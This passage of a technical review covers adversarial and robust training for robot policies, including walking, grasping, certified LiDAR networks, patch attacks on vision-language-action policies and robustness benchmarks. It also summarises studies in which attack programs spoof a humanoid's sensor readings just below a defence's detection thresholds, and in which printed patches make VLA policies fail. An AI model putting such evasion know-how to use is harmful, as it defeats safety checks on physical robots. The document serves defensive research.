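Zhang and colleagues report that SA2RT improved the success rate by 40% overall. On slopes as steep as 22° and steps 16 cm high, the robot tripped and slipped less often with SA2RT than with domain randomization. On sand, the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded 73% of the time.

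The adversary didn't choose this ground, so these results are stronger evidence of robustness than the 95.7%. With 50 trials per policy, the 17-point gap on sand is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. However, 50 pass-or-fail trials can only give even percentages, so the reported 73%, 93% and 95% don't fit the stated design. Zhang and colleagues may have given partial credit or run a different number of trials. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the direction of the result is probably right.

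In the dance test, the robot had to follow 120 seconds of fast movement, a good test because small errors have time to accumulate. With domain randomization, they built up until the robot lost its balance after 65 seconds. With SA2RT it finished the dance, and its joint tracking error was 32% lower. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated the test, and a single fall could be due to chance.

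Repeated attacks on a humanoid show why one round of testing may not be enough. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), agents take turns revising programs that attack the robot and programs that defend it. The defence first checked that messages arrived in order and that reported positions were plausible. A later attack raised the robot's reported progress slowly enough to stay within the defence's speed limit. Another kept its false rotation readings just below the detection threshold.

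The humanoid reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack. Attacks alone stopped it in 30 of 40 runs. With both attack and defence running, it reached the goal in 25 of 120 runs. Eleven of those successes came in the 90 runs that used attacks already known to work. The other 14 came in the 30 runs with attacks that had failed on their own, so the defence itself may sometimes have stopped the robot. These are software defences rather than retrained walking policies, but they carry the same risk that each fix gives the next attacker something specific to get around.

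### Early experiments with arms and hands

Some of the first physical tests of adversarial training used an arm. *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016), published the year before RARL, trained a two-armed Baxter robot to pick up objects. A force sensor can detect that the gripper is holding something, but not that the grip is secure. The paper therefore added an adversary that tried to shake the object loose, choosing among 15 combinations of hand position and direction. A later adversary used the other arm to snatch the object, choosing among 36 ways to grab it.

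The grasping network learned to predict a score for each possible grasp. A failed grasp scored 0, and a successful one scored

$$1-c\,p_{\text{adv}},$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's estimated chance of breaking the grip with its best move and $c$ is a chosen weight. With $c=1$, a grasp that the adversary could break 80% of the time would score only 0.2, so the robot learned to prefer grips that hold.

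The finished networks faced ten new objects, with ten attempts at each:

| Training | Success, weak grip | Success, full grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | **65%** | **82%** |

The full-grip tests also used rubber-covered fingers and considered more possible grasps. In both columns the robot only had to pick up and lift the object, so the test was independent of the adversary. The baseline had learned from 56,000 grasps and the adversarial version from about 51,000, so extra data can't explain the gain. But with a full grip, only five objects became easier to pick up. Four stayed the same, and successful lifts of a hand tool fell from ten in ten attempts to six. The advantage of snatching over shaking alone was just two lifts in a hundred.

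In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the second arm with people. Twenty-five users, five for each of five objects, each spent about ten minutes pressing keys to try to pull an object from a simulated Baxter robot's gripper. The researchers then tested the robot's grasps 50 times with random pulls. The robot kept hold of a bottle in 40% of tests after training with any of the five users, compared with 4% after training alone. It kept hold of a half-nut in 36% of tests whether it had trained with any of the users or alone, because ordinary training had already found the secure grasps.

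Duan and colleagues expected people to be better adversaries than a learned program because people understand how objects move, but found no significant difference. Almost any pull would dislodge a badly held bottle, so this understanding helped little. One user became lenient and avoided the pulls that the robot handled poorly. The final test used random pulls, which made it reasonably independent of the training, but five users per object is a small sample, and nobody tested the grasps on a physical arm.

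Both studies tested on milder conditions than their adversaries created. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, looked at stronger ones. They trained a three-fingered claw to turn an object while an adversary added disturbances to its joint commands. In training, each disturbance could be up to 0.6 times the largest command. The table gives success rates over 50 runs per setting:

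| Largest disturbance | Ordinary policy, adversary | Hardened policy, adversary | Ordinary policy, random | Hardened policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | **86%** | 88% | **98%** |
| 0.8 | 0% | **4%** | 82% | **94%** |
| 1.0 | 0% | **2%** | 38% | **92%** |

The hardened policy lost almost all its protection against the adversary just beyond the training limit, but it still handled random disturbances well. Jian and colleagues attacked both policies with the adversary from training, so the 86% has the same weakness as SA2RT's 95.7%. The random disturbances are the more independent test, and the gain against them at full size was large, from 38% to 92%. Trials on a physical claw showed the same general pattern.

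### Moving the object during a grasp

These arm and hand experiments are now dated. Robots today learn longer tasks from camera images and human demonstrations, but good performance in undisturbed conditions is still a poor guide to robustness. In the physical robot tests in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), one imitation method closed a trash bin in 93% of undisturbed trials and 7% of disturbed ones. The paper's own method, SiLRI, lost 47% of its success on a task of hanging up a decorative knot, mainly because the gripper failed to close after reaching the knot.

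*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the robot's simulated training examples to try to prevent such failures. The task is to move an object, such as a red plug, from a deep bin to one next to it. When the simulated gripper gets close, the program shifts the object by 2 to 20 cm along each horizontal axis and turns it to a random angle. A motion planner then computes a new path to it. This happens up to three times in a run, so the training data include many examples of recovering from a disturbance.

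The test used a physical Galaxea R1 humanoid running a large pre-trained model called $\pi_0$. Training combined the simulated examples with 35 human demonstrations. A person abruptly moved the object while the robot was reaching for it.

| Simulated training examples | Gripper reached the object | Task completed on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Object stays still | 30% | 25% |
| Object moves | **80%** | **60%** |
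| Object moves, photorealistic scenes | **80%** | **60%** |

The photorealistic scenes made no difference here, so the gain appears to come from the moving objects. Each setting had 20 trials, and the number completed rose from 5 to 12. If the training made no difference, a gain at least that large would still occur about 3% of the time. The result is promising but rests on one task and one robot, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. A person, not the training program, moved the object in the tests, but the robot had practised with the same kind of disturbance.

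Dong and colleagues call their training examples adversarial, but the program shifts the object at random instead of searching for the most harmful shifts. By the usual definition, this is domain randomization applied in the middle of a run. The baseline had no such shifts, so the experiment shows the value of practising recovery, not of searching for worst cases. Testing the value of that search would require a policy trained against an adversary that chooses where to move the object, with the same limits and number of examples.

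## What adversarial training of perception costs a robot

Training against physical disturbances made the quadruped and the humanoid little or no worse at ordinary walking. Training a perception network against altered sensor readings has a much worse record, mainly because of two studies from 2021 and 2022 in which robots trained this way misread gestures, got stuck and drove off the road. Those results are dated and come from networks built for a single task. Since 2025, researchers have found a much smaller loss of performance in large pretrained policies.

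### A robot that follows its operator

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a four-wheeled robot that a person switches on and off with gestures. While it is on, it follows the person from about a metre away. One network classifies camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle". A second network takes readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance along 541 rays, and outputs one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward".

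Lechner and colleagues trained three versions of the camera network. For each, they took ResNet50, an image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs, and retrained only its last few layers on 1,825 images of gestures. The adversary could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most $\varepsilon$ steps. Each version then controlled the physical robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask. The last column counts only the mistakes that switched the robot on or off.

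| Pixel budget $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

With adversarial training at $\varepsilon=1$, the robot did as well as with ordinary training. At $\varepsilon=2$, a change too small for a person to see, it misread 18 gestures, nine times as many as with ordinary training. Even so, the network trained at $\varepsilon=2$ had not become robust. It classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, while answering "idle" every time would have scored about 45%, judging from a slightly larger version of the data. Because this defence failed, its results don't show how many errors a successful one would cause, and there might be fewer. Retraining only the last layers may partly explain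 the failure, because the earlier layers kept passing the alterations on.

For the LiDAR network, the main danger was driving into something. Lechner and colleagues therefore generalized adversarial training to what they call safety-domain training. A safety domain $D_i$ is a set of readings that all require the same kind of answer, $z_i$. Here the readings are scans with an object right in front of the robot, and any answer except driving forward is acceptable. Training minimizes

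$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_i}\mathcal L\big(z_i,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on $n$ training samples, the second is the average of the worst losses in $k$ safety domains, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Adversarial training on images is the special case in which each domain is a small neighbourhood of one training image and the first part is missing. For the LiDAR, Lechner and colleagues bounded the worst losses with interval bound propagation, so the trained networks are certified never to output a forward command for any scan in a safety domain.

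| Safety level | Scans for which the robot must not drive forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 84.7% | **7 of 7** |
| 1 | Three adjacent front rays under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One front ray under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One front ray under 20 cm, the others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the uncertified network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack on its readings could make it output "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks can't produce that output in the same situation. However, at level 1 the robot already failed to get around some boxes and down a narrow hallway, and at level 3 it failed even the simplest scenario.

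Some of this loss probably comes from the method rather than the rule. A safety domain lets every ray vary independently, so it contains scans that no room could produce, such as ones where neighbouring rays alternate between 10 cm and 3 m. Interval bounds are also loose, so the network has to satisfy a stricter rule than the one in the table. For a rule this simple, a check outside the network could block forward commands whenever a front ray reads under 20 cm, which would give the same guarantee without retraining. No such check can be written for images, because nobody can specify which pixel values make up a gesture.

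### Three kinds of error and a theorem

Two networks with the same accuracy can fail in different ways on a moving robot, so Lechner and colleagues define three kinds of error using a loss threshold $\eta$. A transient error is a loss above $\eta$ on one reading when every other reading within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it has a loss below $\eta$, as when a network misreads one frame of a steady video. A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every reading, as when a controller always steers too far left. A conditional error is an average loss above $\eta$ on one set of readings and below $\eta$ on the rest, as when a robot fails only in narrow spaces.

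Their theorem concerns conditional errors. Let $D$ be all the safety domains together, and suppose that training stops once the worst loss anywhere in $D$ is at most $\delta$. Then, for new data from the same source as the training samples,

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\,\big|\,x\in D\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\,\big|\,x\notin D\big].$$

In other words, the network does no better outside the safety domains than inside them. The proof has two steps:

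1. Inside $D$, the loss on any reading is at most the worst loss in its domain, which is at most $\delta$. The average inside is therefore at most $\delta$ too. This step requires the data and the safety domains to agree on the right answer.
2. Outside $D$, the average loss on new data is at least the training loss, because networks normally do better on samples they have trained on. If the training loss is at least $\delta$, so is the average outside.

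The second step has a small gap, since the training loss bounds the average over all new data, not just the data outside $D$. This is easy to repair, because if the overall average is at least $\delta$ and the average inside $D$ is at most $\delta$, the average outside must be at least $\delta$.

More seriously, the theorem as stated assumes only that the total training loss, including the safety term, is at least $\delta$, but the proof works only if the ordinary loss alone is that large. Suppose $\delta=0.10$, $\lambda=1$, the ordinary loss is 0.02 and the safety term is 0.09. The total is 0.11, so the stated assumption holds. But the average loss could be 0.06 inside $D$ and 0.03 outside, the reverse of the theorem's conclusion. The theorem is correct under the stronger assumption, but that assumption may seldom hold in practice. The level 1 network classified 99.7% of its training samples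 correctly, so its ordinary loss was probably tiny, and $\delta$ would have to be at least as small.

Even the corrected theorem doesn't prove that safety-domain training causes errors, because it compares one network's losses in two regions, not the losses from two ways of training. Suppose ordinary training gives an average loss of 0.30 inside $D$ and 0.20 outside, and safety-domain training gives 0.05 inside and 0.15 outside. The inequality holds for the second network, even though its loss is lower than the first network's in both regions.

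Lechner and colleagues also argue that the extra errors lie close to the border of a safety domain. They assume that readings far apart don't affect each other's errors and that retraining changes nothing by itself, so any reading whose error gets worse must lie within some distance $K$ of a domain. (The printed condition reverses the inequality, which puts the errors at least $K$ away.) The first assumption is doubtful, since each weight in a neural network affects its output for many readings.

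The robot behaved roughly as predicted. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, close to the border, and the networks at stricter levels also failed in every scenario where the level 1 network did. The evidence for transient errors is weaker. Lechner and colleagues infer them from the camera network at $\varepsilon=2$, which made mistakes in all seven scenarios. But that network got 28% of the unaltered validation images wrong, too many to count as isolated misreadings.

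### Larger networks and better training methods

In a 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested whether five newer techniques would change the earlier conclusion: larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of small squares), smoother activation functions, more careful training settings, and adversarial weight perturbation. The last technique applies harmful changes to the network's weights as well as to the images during training, so that small changes to the final weights do little damage. The study covers 456 trained models and three tasks.

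In the driving task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. For each type of network and each training budget $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 8, the car drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer and winter, which were in the training data, and autumn and night, which were not. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network could drive safely at the larger budgets, though the enlarged convolutional network and the vision transformer did best. Adversarial training made every type of network worse in the unseen conditions, especially autumn. Resistance to tiny changes in every pixel evidently didn't help with the large change in how a road looks in autumn.

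The gesture task gave a more encouraging result. This time Lechner and colleagues retrained all the layers, and they collected 459 new test images to imitate real use:

| Network and training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | **94.1%** | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, $\varepsilon=8$ | 47.2% | 58.0% |
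| Large vision transformer, $\varepsilon=8$, weight perturbation | 88.9% | **89.7%** |

The attacks in the last column changed each colour value by up to 8 steps. They used validation images from the older data set, which is why a network can score higher under attack than on the test.

On the large transformer, adversarial training with weight perturbation cost no test accuracy at all. Its score was 3 points higher than with ordinary training, which is within the variation between training runs. Compared with the best ordinary network, it gives up about 5 points of test accuracy and gains 89 points under attack. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images, the two networks do equally well when

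$$5.2\,(1-q)=88.9\,q,$$

or at $q$ of about 5.5%. Few robots are under attack that often, so the ordinary network would usually still be the better choice, but the gap is far smaller than in 2021.

On the LiDAR task, making the network 16 times larger raised accuracy at levels 2 and 3 by only about 2 points. No certified network reached 80% validation accuracy, the minimum for acceptable driving in the earlier tests on the robot.

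Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude. The driving and LiDAR results support this conclusion, but the gesture results support it much less. Lechner and colleagues also thought that combining several methods, as in the last row of the table, might eventually close the gap.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of vision-language-action policies

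A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. It builds on a large model pretrained on images and text. An attacker can make many of these policies fail by placing a patch, a small printed pattern, in the camera's view.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, harden only the visual encoder, the part of the policy that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the network. Their fine-tuning minimizes

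$$\mathbb E_v\Big[\alpha\,\big\|E(v)-E_0(v)\big\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $v$ an image, and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch on it. With $\alpha=0.5$, half of the objective keeps the encoder's output on ordinary images the same as before, and the other half makes its output on a patched image match the output on the clean one. At each of 50,000 steps, the program first changes the patch to do more harm and then updates the encoder. Every 1,000 steps it starts again from a random patch, so that the encoder doesn't adapt to a single pattern. The rest of the policy stays as it was.

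The tests used OpenVLA, an openly available policy, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of arm tasks. A patch covering 5% of the image made the original policy fail every time. After fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 34% of attacked runs, ranging from 61% on one set of tasks to 9% on the longest tasks. Fine-tuning lowered its success rate on images without a patch by only about 1.5 percentage points.

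Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to three policies in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, with 500 simulated runs for each figure. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that also uses a wrist camera, and both of its cameras were attacked.

| Policy and LIBERO task set | No patch, before | No patch, after | Patch, before | Patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% | 77.2% | 0% | 60.4% |
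| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% | 51.0% | 0% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% | 96.4% | 22.2% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| $\pi_0$, Goal | 93.8% | 92.2% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| $\pi_0$, Long | 81.0% | 78.6% | 32.8% | 72.6% |

All six scores without a patch fell, by 1.7 points on average. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all six together suggest that adversarial training still lowers the scores of large pretrained policies when there is no patch. The loss is small next to the 26 points of accuracy that the camera network lost in 2021.

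The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a patch hides only a small part of the image, whereas the 2021 adversary could change every pixel. Half of the newer training objective also preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary images, while the older camera network trained only on altered ones. These results therefore don't show that a large policy could resist whole-image attacks with as little loss of performance.

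The training also gives less protection against patches it did not include. When Zhang and colleagues trained new patches against the hardened OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate under attack fell from 96.2% to 85.4% on the Goal tasks and from 85.2% to 43.8% on the Long tasks. Against a different kind of patch, which draws the network's attention away from the objects in the scene, the hardened OpenVLA had success rates of only 2.8% and 1.0%.

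*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents SARF, a method for defending against that second patch. SARF also retrains only the encoder, but it adds a penalty if the part of the network that chooses the action attends to different places in the image than the original policy did. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SARF raised OpenVLA's success under the attention patch to 73.0% on Goal and 43.2% on Long. It also did better than the older method against the first kind of patch, and it reduced success by at most 0.4 points when no patch was present. On a physical arm, it raised success under the attention patch from 23% to 65%.

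Changing the encoder too much can again reduce success in ordinary runs. Zhang and colleagues recorded how hardening had changed the encoder's weights on two sets of tasks, averaged the two changes, and added the result to policies for other tasks. When they scaled the average up by 1.35 to match the typical size of a single change, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.2% of ordinary Goal runs and 95.4% of attacked ones. When they doubled the average instead, these rates fell to 86.4% and 74.2%.

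On a physical arm, fine-tuning raised $\pi_0$'s success rate under a printed patch from 20.3% to 48.5%, averaged over four tasks with 100 trials each. Zhang and colleagues report success rates without a patch only for the original policy, which averaged 68.0%, so we can't tell from these trials whether fine-tuning made the policy worse when no patch is present.

### Faults that no attacker designed

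Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, trained $\pi_0$ against a broader set of problems, including noisy cameras, badly worded instructions and errors in the arm's movements. One part of the training adds the most harmful small error to each demonstrated movement. Another chooses which type of image or instruction fault to practise next, by picking the type $i$ with the highest value of

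$$r_i+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

Here $r_i$ measures how much the fault has recently raised the loss, $n$ is the number of updates so far, $n_i$ is the number that used fault $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours harmful faults, and the second keeps training from neglecting any fault for long. Training also adds worst-case pixel noise of up to 8 steps, the largest budget in the 2022 driving tests.

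| Training of $\pi_0$ | No perturbation | Average over 17 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **96.0%** | 62.6% |
| Domain randomization over input faults | 94.8% | 61.8% |
| RobustVLA without the selection rule | 94.9% | 69.3% |
| RobustVLA | 95.5% | **76.6%** |

Adversarial training lowered nominal success by half a point, less than domain randomization did, and domain randomization brought no benefit on average. The selection rule alone added 7.3 points, so searching for harmful faults clearly helped here. The gains were largest for image faults. Against external forces, which weren't part of the training, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The 17 tests also left out worst-case pixel noise, so they don't show whether the policy would withstand the kind of attack Lechner and colleagues studied.

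On a physical arm, the ordinary and hardened policies both succeeded in every undisturbed trial. With 100 demonstrations of one task, the hardened policy succeeded in 95% of disturbed trials and the ordinary one in 65%, so extra demonstrations alone didn't make the ordinary policy as robust.

### Costs that a benchmark can miss

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, give a reason to expect robustness training to do some harm even when benchmark scores hold up. Training on clean images rewards a policy for using fine detail, while training on corrupted images rewards it for ignoring detail that might be false. They therefore train first on increasingly severe corruptions and then on clean data alone. On OpenVLA, this raised success by up to 12.6 points under the corruption types used in training and by up to 7.8 points under new types.

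In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found a policy that had learned to ignore a detail it needed. They used a search to choose the settings of a coloured spotlight, which cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small policy, to zero on three sets of LIBERO tasks. Training on images with randomly altered colours seemed to solve the problem. Under the spotlight, the success rate rose to between 47% and 93%. Without it, the rate changed by less than 2 percentage points on two sets but fell from 58.4% to 50.2% on the third.

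But the retrained policy did just as well when the images were grey, because it had almost stopped using colour. LIBERO rarely asks a robot to tell apart two objects of the same shape by their colour, so the benchmark hardly registered the loss. A physical arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball on command exposed it, in 80 trials per figure:

| Training of SmolVLA | Normal light | Spotlight |
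|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Hue, saturation and brightness varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Saturation and brightness varied, hue fixed | **95.0%** | **88.8%** |

When training varied every colour property, the arm did about as well as choosing between the two balls at random, and 90% of its failures in normal light came from grasping the wrong ball. Keeping the hue fixed during training avoided the problem. The effect was much weaker on a second policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, which often confused the colours even after ordinary training.

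These random colour changes are domain randomization, like HyperSim's shifting objects, although Watanabe and colleagues call them adversarial training. An adversary that could choose the hue would be even more likely to make a red ball look blue, so training on the worst case would probably teach the policy to ignore colour too.

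## Checking whether the robustness carries over to deployment

Robustness tests can fail to reveal a weakness, much as LIBERO failed to reveal SmolVLA's colour blindness. Researchers usually test a new method on the kind of disturbance they designed it for, so an engineer can learn little from a good result about what else can go wrong on a robot.

### A common test for 23 methods

*RobustRLlib*, published in October 2026, runs the same tests on 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones, using 273 disturbance settings. An earlier benchmark, described in *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, 2025), included only four robust methods and exposed significant weaknesses in both robust and standard algorithms.

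The main comparison uses 14 of the robust methods, all 6 standard ones and 220 of the settings. The simulated tasks cover walking, handling objects, finding a way through mazes, and driving. Each method trains five times from different random starting points. The experimenters then freeze the policies and run each one 20 times per setting. Because returns on different tasks have different units, they convert the mean return $\bar R$ into a score:

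$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}} .$$

For Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20.27, the return of a policy that acts at random, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. Each task has equal weight in the overall average.

The score allows averaging over tasks, but 50 points don't mean the same thing on every task. On one maze task, for example, the upper reference is an ordinary trained policy, not an expert. The score also can't distinguish a hopper that always earns half the expert's return from one that hops perfectly in half its runs and falls over at once in the others, and that difference matters a great deal on hardware.

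The settings come in four levels of severity. For the hopper, they change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The robust methods average 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the most severe, where both groups score much lower.

Even this lead makes the robust methods look better than they are. Each one adds something to a standard algorithm, and some of them start from a better algorithm than others. *RobustRLlib* therefore also compares methods with their own base algorithms where it can:

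| Kind of method | Lead over the six standard methods | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physical conditions in training (RARL, domain randomization) | 9.6 | **6.6** | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Altered learning procedure in a simulator (ATLA and others) | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Generative model of the physics, learned from recorded data | **9.8** | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

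The generative methods have the largest lead in the table, but most of it comes from the underlying algorithm, and the rest could be chance. Methods that train in a simulator show a real but modest gain.

### RARL, ATLA and domain randomization side by side

A second set of tests changes one thing at a time on the hopper, with five settings each for the physics, the sensor readings, the motor commands and the timing. The table compares domain randomization, RARL, and the version of ATLA that adds a memory and a smoothness penalty to the learned adversary.

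| | Domain randomization | ATLA with memory and penalty | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed during training | Gravity, body shape and motor strength, by up to 10% | Sensor readings, by up to 0.075 in normalized units | A force of up to 5 N on the foot |
| Training steps for the policy | 1 million | About 5 million | 2 million |
| Where it did best of all the methods trained in simulation | Physics, delay | Sensor readings, motor commands | None of these four |

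A designer who chose a method by its stated target would have been right about half the time. Domain randomization performed best under delay, although it had not trained with any. ATLA performed best when commands were altered, although its adversary had falsified only readings. RARL is meant to withstand changes in physics, but domain randomization did better on those.

This comparison is unfair to RARL, though. RARL's adversary pushed the foot with at most 5 N, whereas the test pushes the torso with 60 N. Three of the five physics tests change motor strength, which domain randomization also varied during training, over a narrower range. ATLA trained for two and a half times as many steps as RARL, and its memory may account for part of its success. The comparison also uses only one simulated robot, which has one leg. The results are a good reason to test every method on every kind of disturbance,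 but they can't show which method is best.

### Combined changes and late commands

*RobustRLlib* ran its combined tests only on the strongest method trained in simulation (ATLA with memory and penalty) and the strongest one trained on recorded data. The hopper faced changes in friction, mass and motor strength, along with pushes, noisy torques, and commands that arrived 8 to 16 milliseconds late.

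Delay alone lowered the hopper's score by about two thirds. Changes in physics lowered it further, and the combination lowered it most. With everything combined, both methods scored less than half their nominal scores on the hopper and on a second task, in which an arm pushes an object. Given the loss from delay alone, the hopper probably kept less than a third. Delay affected the arm less than the hopper. The arm lost more from a displaced goal, which lowered its score by about a quarter.

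Delay is so harmful to a walking robot because the robot keeps falling while it waits. A robot whose centre of mass is at height $h$ topples roughly like an upside-down pendulum, so a growing lean is multiplied in $t$ seconds by

$$e^{\,t\sqrt{g/h}},$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At a height of 0.7 metres and a delay of 80 milliseconds, the factor is 1.35. The robot measures a lean of 3° and computes the right correction for it, but by the time the motors respond the lean is 4°. An arm above a table has no such problem, because it can usually stop and wait.

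Delay also exposed a weakness in policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The experimenters trained policies in simulation with five methods, using the same number of interactions for each. They measured each policy's return in five conditions beyond the reference training ranges, and separately counted how often it stayed up for 20 seconds when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the delayed runs, so return alone was a poor basis for choosing which policy to put on the robot.

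SPiDR, a method with an explicit safety limit, did best under delay. It trains on randomized simulators and adds a penalty wherever their predictions of what happens next differ. RAPO similarly becomes more pessimistic where its simulators differ.

In another test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer under 14 unfamiliar conditions. Domain randomization matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6% but exceeded the limit on total joint strain in every run, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84% of runs. This isn't surprising, because ordinary domain randomization has no term for the limit in its objective, but the success rate alone would not have shown the difference.

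The last test used $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action policy, on the task of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest changes tested, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under a blurred camera image. The blur altered the image by 13%, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and did almost no harm, so the size of a change in the pixels is evidently a poor guide to the damage it does. These percentages measure how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration, not how often it inserted the battery. The arm could stray from the recording and still succeed, or follow it closely and miss the slot.

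### Is richer randomness enough?

Domain randomization's good results support the view that robots need more varied random disturbances in training rather than an adversary. The best recent evidence for this view is *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, which uses randomly drawn networks to compute extra torques and forces from the robot's state. The robot, TOCABI, is a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg.

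The success rates alone understate the strength of one comparison from that study. The test varied the simulator's parameters over the ranges that the domain-randomized policy had trained on, but of these variations, the torque-trained policy had trained only with the delays.

| Training | Failures in 2,048 runs, original ranges | Failures in 2,048 runs, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter ranges | 120 | 216 |
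| Random forces that ignore the robot's state | 362 | 452 |
| Random torques and forces that depend on the state | **6** | **33** |

The benefit seems to come from disturbances that vary with the robot's posture and movement, as real errors in a motor or a joint do. Pushing the robot isn't enough by itself, since random forces that didn't depend on its state did worse than ordinary domain randomization. The torque-trained policy's failures still rose more than fivefold under the wider ranges, but from a very low number.

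A harder simulation combined soft, uneven ground with altered feet. All three policies trained on parameter ranges fell within six seconds. Of the three trained with state-independent forces, one fell after 12 seconds and another after 52. The three torque-trained policies walked for the full minute, but averaged 0.47 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

On the physical robot, the three kinds of training gave similar results on the laboratory floor. The experimenters then added 3 kg to each foot, mounted extra batteries on the body, and had TOCABI walk over a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Again, all three policies trained on parameter ranges fell, all three trained with state-dependent torques succeeded, and those trained with state-independent forces had mixed results. If parameter ranges and state-dependent torques were equally good, three falls and three successes would split this way only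 one time in 20. This is respectable evidence from a small experiment, and its agreement with the simulated tests strengthens it.

The study used no learned adversary in training or testing, so it doesn't show that searching for the worst case is unnecessary. In principle, random drawing could produce any network that turns the robot's state into torques, including a learned adversary. But each network has 1,024 weights in its middle layer alone, and training covered the equivalent of about 200,000 full-length disturbed runs, so nearly all the possible networks went untried. ANYmal's first policy survived a thousand random pushes but fell every time against a learned adversary with the same force limit.

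State-dependent random torques therefore look like a good default for training, and they avoid the instability of a second learner, but testing still needs an adversary. An adversary could choose the network's weights, within the same limits of 50 N·m and 80 N, and attack the finished TOCABI policies in simulation. This would take little effort and would directly test the view that training needs an adversary too. If the policies withstand these attacks, the case for training with an adversary becomes much weaker.

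Another response to the limits of randomization is to adapt the policy after deployment. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, adjust a learned model of the robot's dynamics to the conditions it meets and align the policy with that model. Their two-legged robot coped with a load of 80% of its own weight and with an oiled floor. But adaptation changes the policy that passed the earlier tests, so the adaptation procedure needs testing too.

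### Choosing which checkpoint to deploy

Designers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. Late in training, the reward fluctuates but stops rising, so many checkpoints look equally good. In practice, people often try several on the robot and keep one that works, which is slow and risks a fall with each trial.

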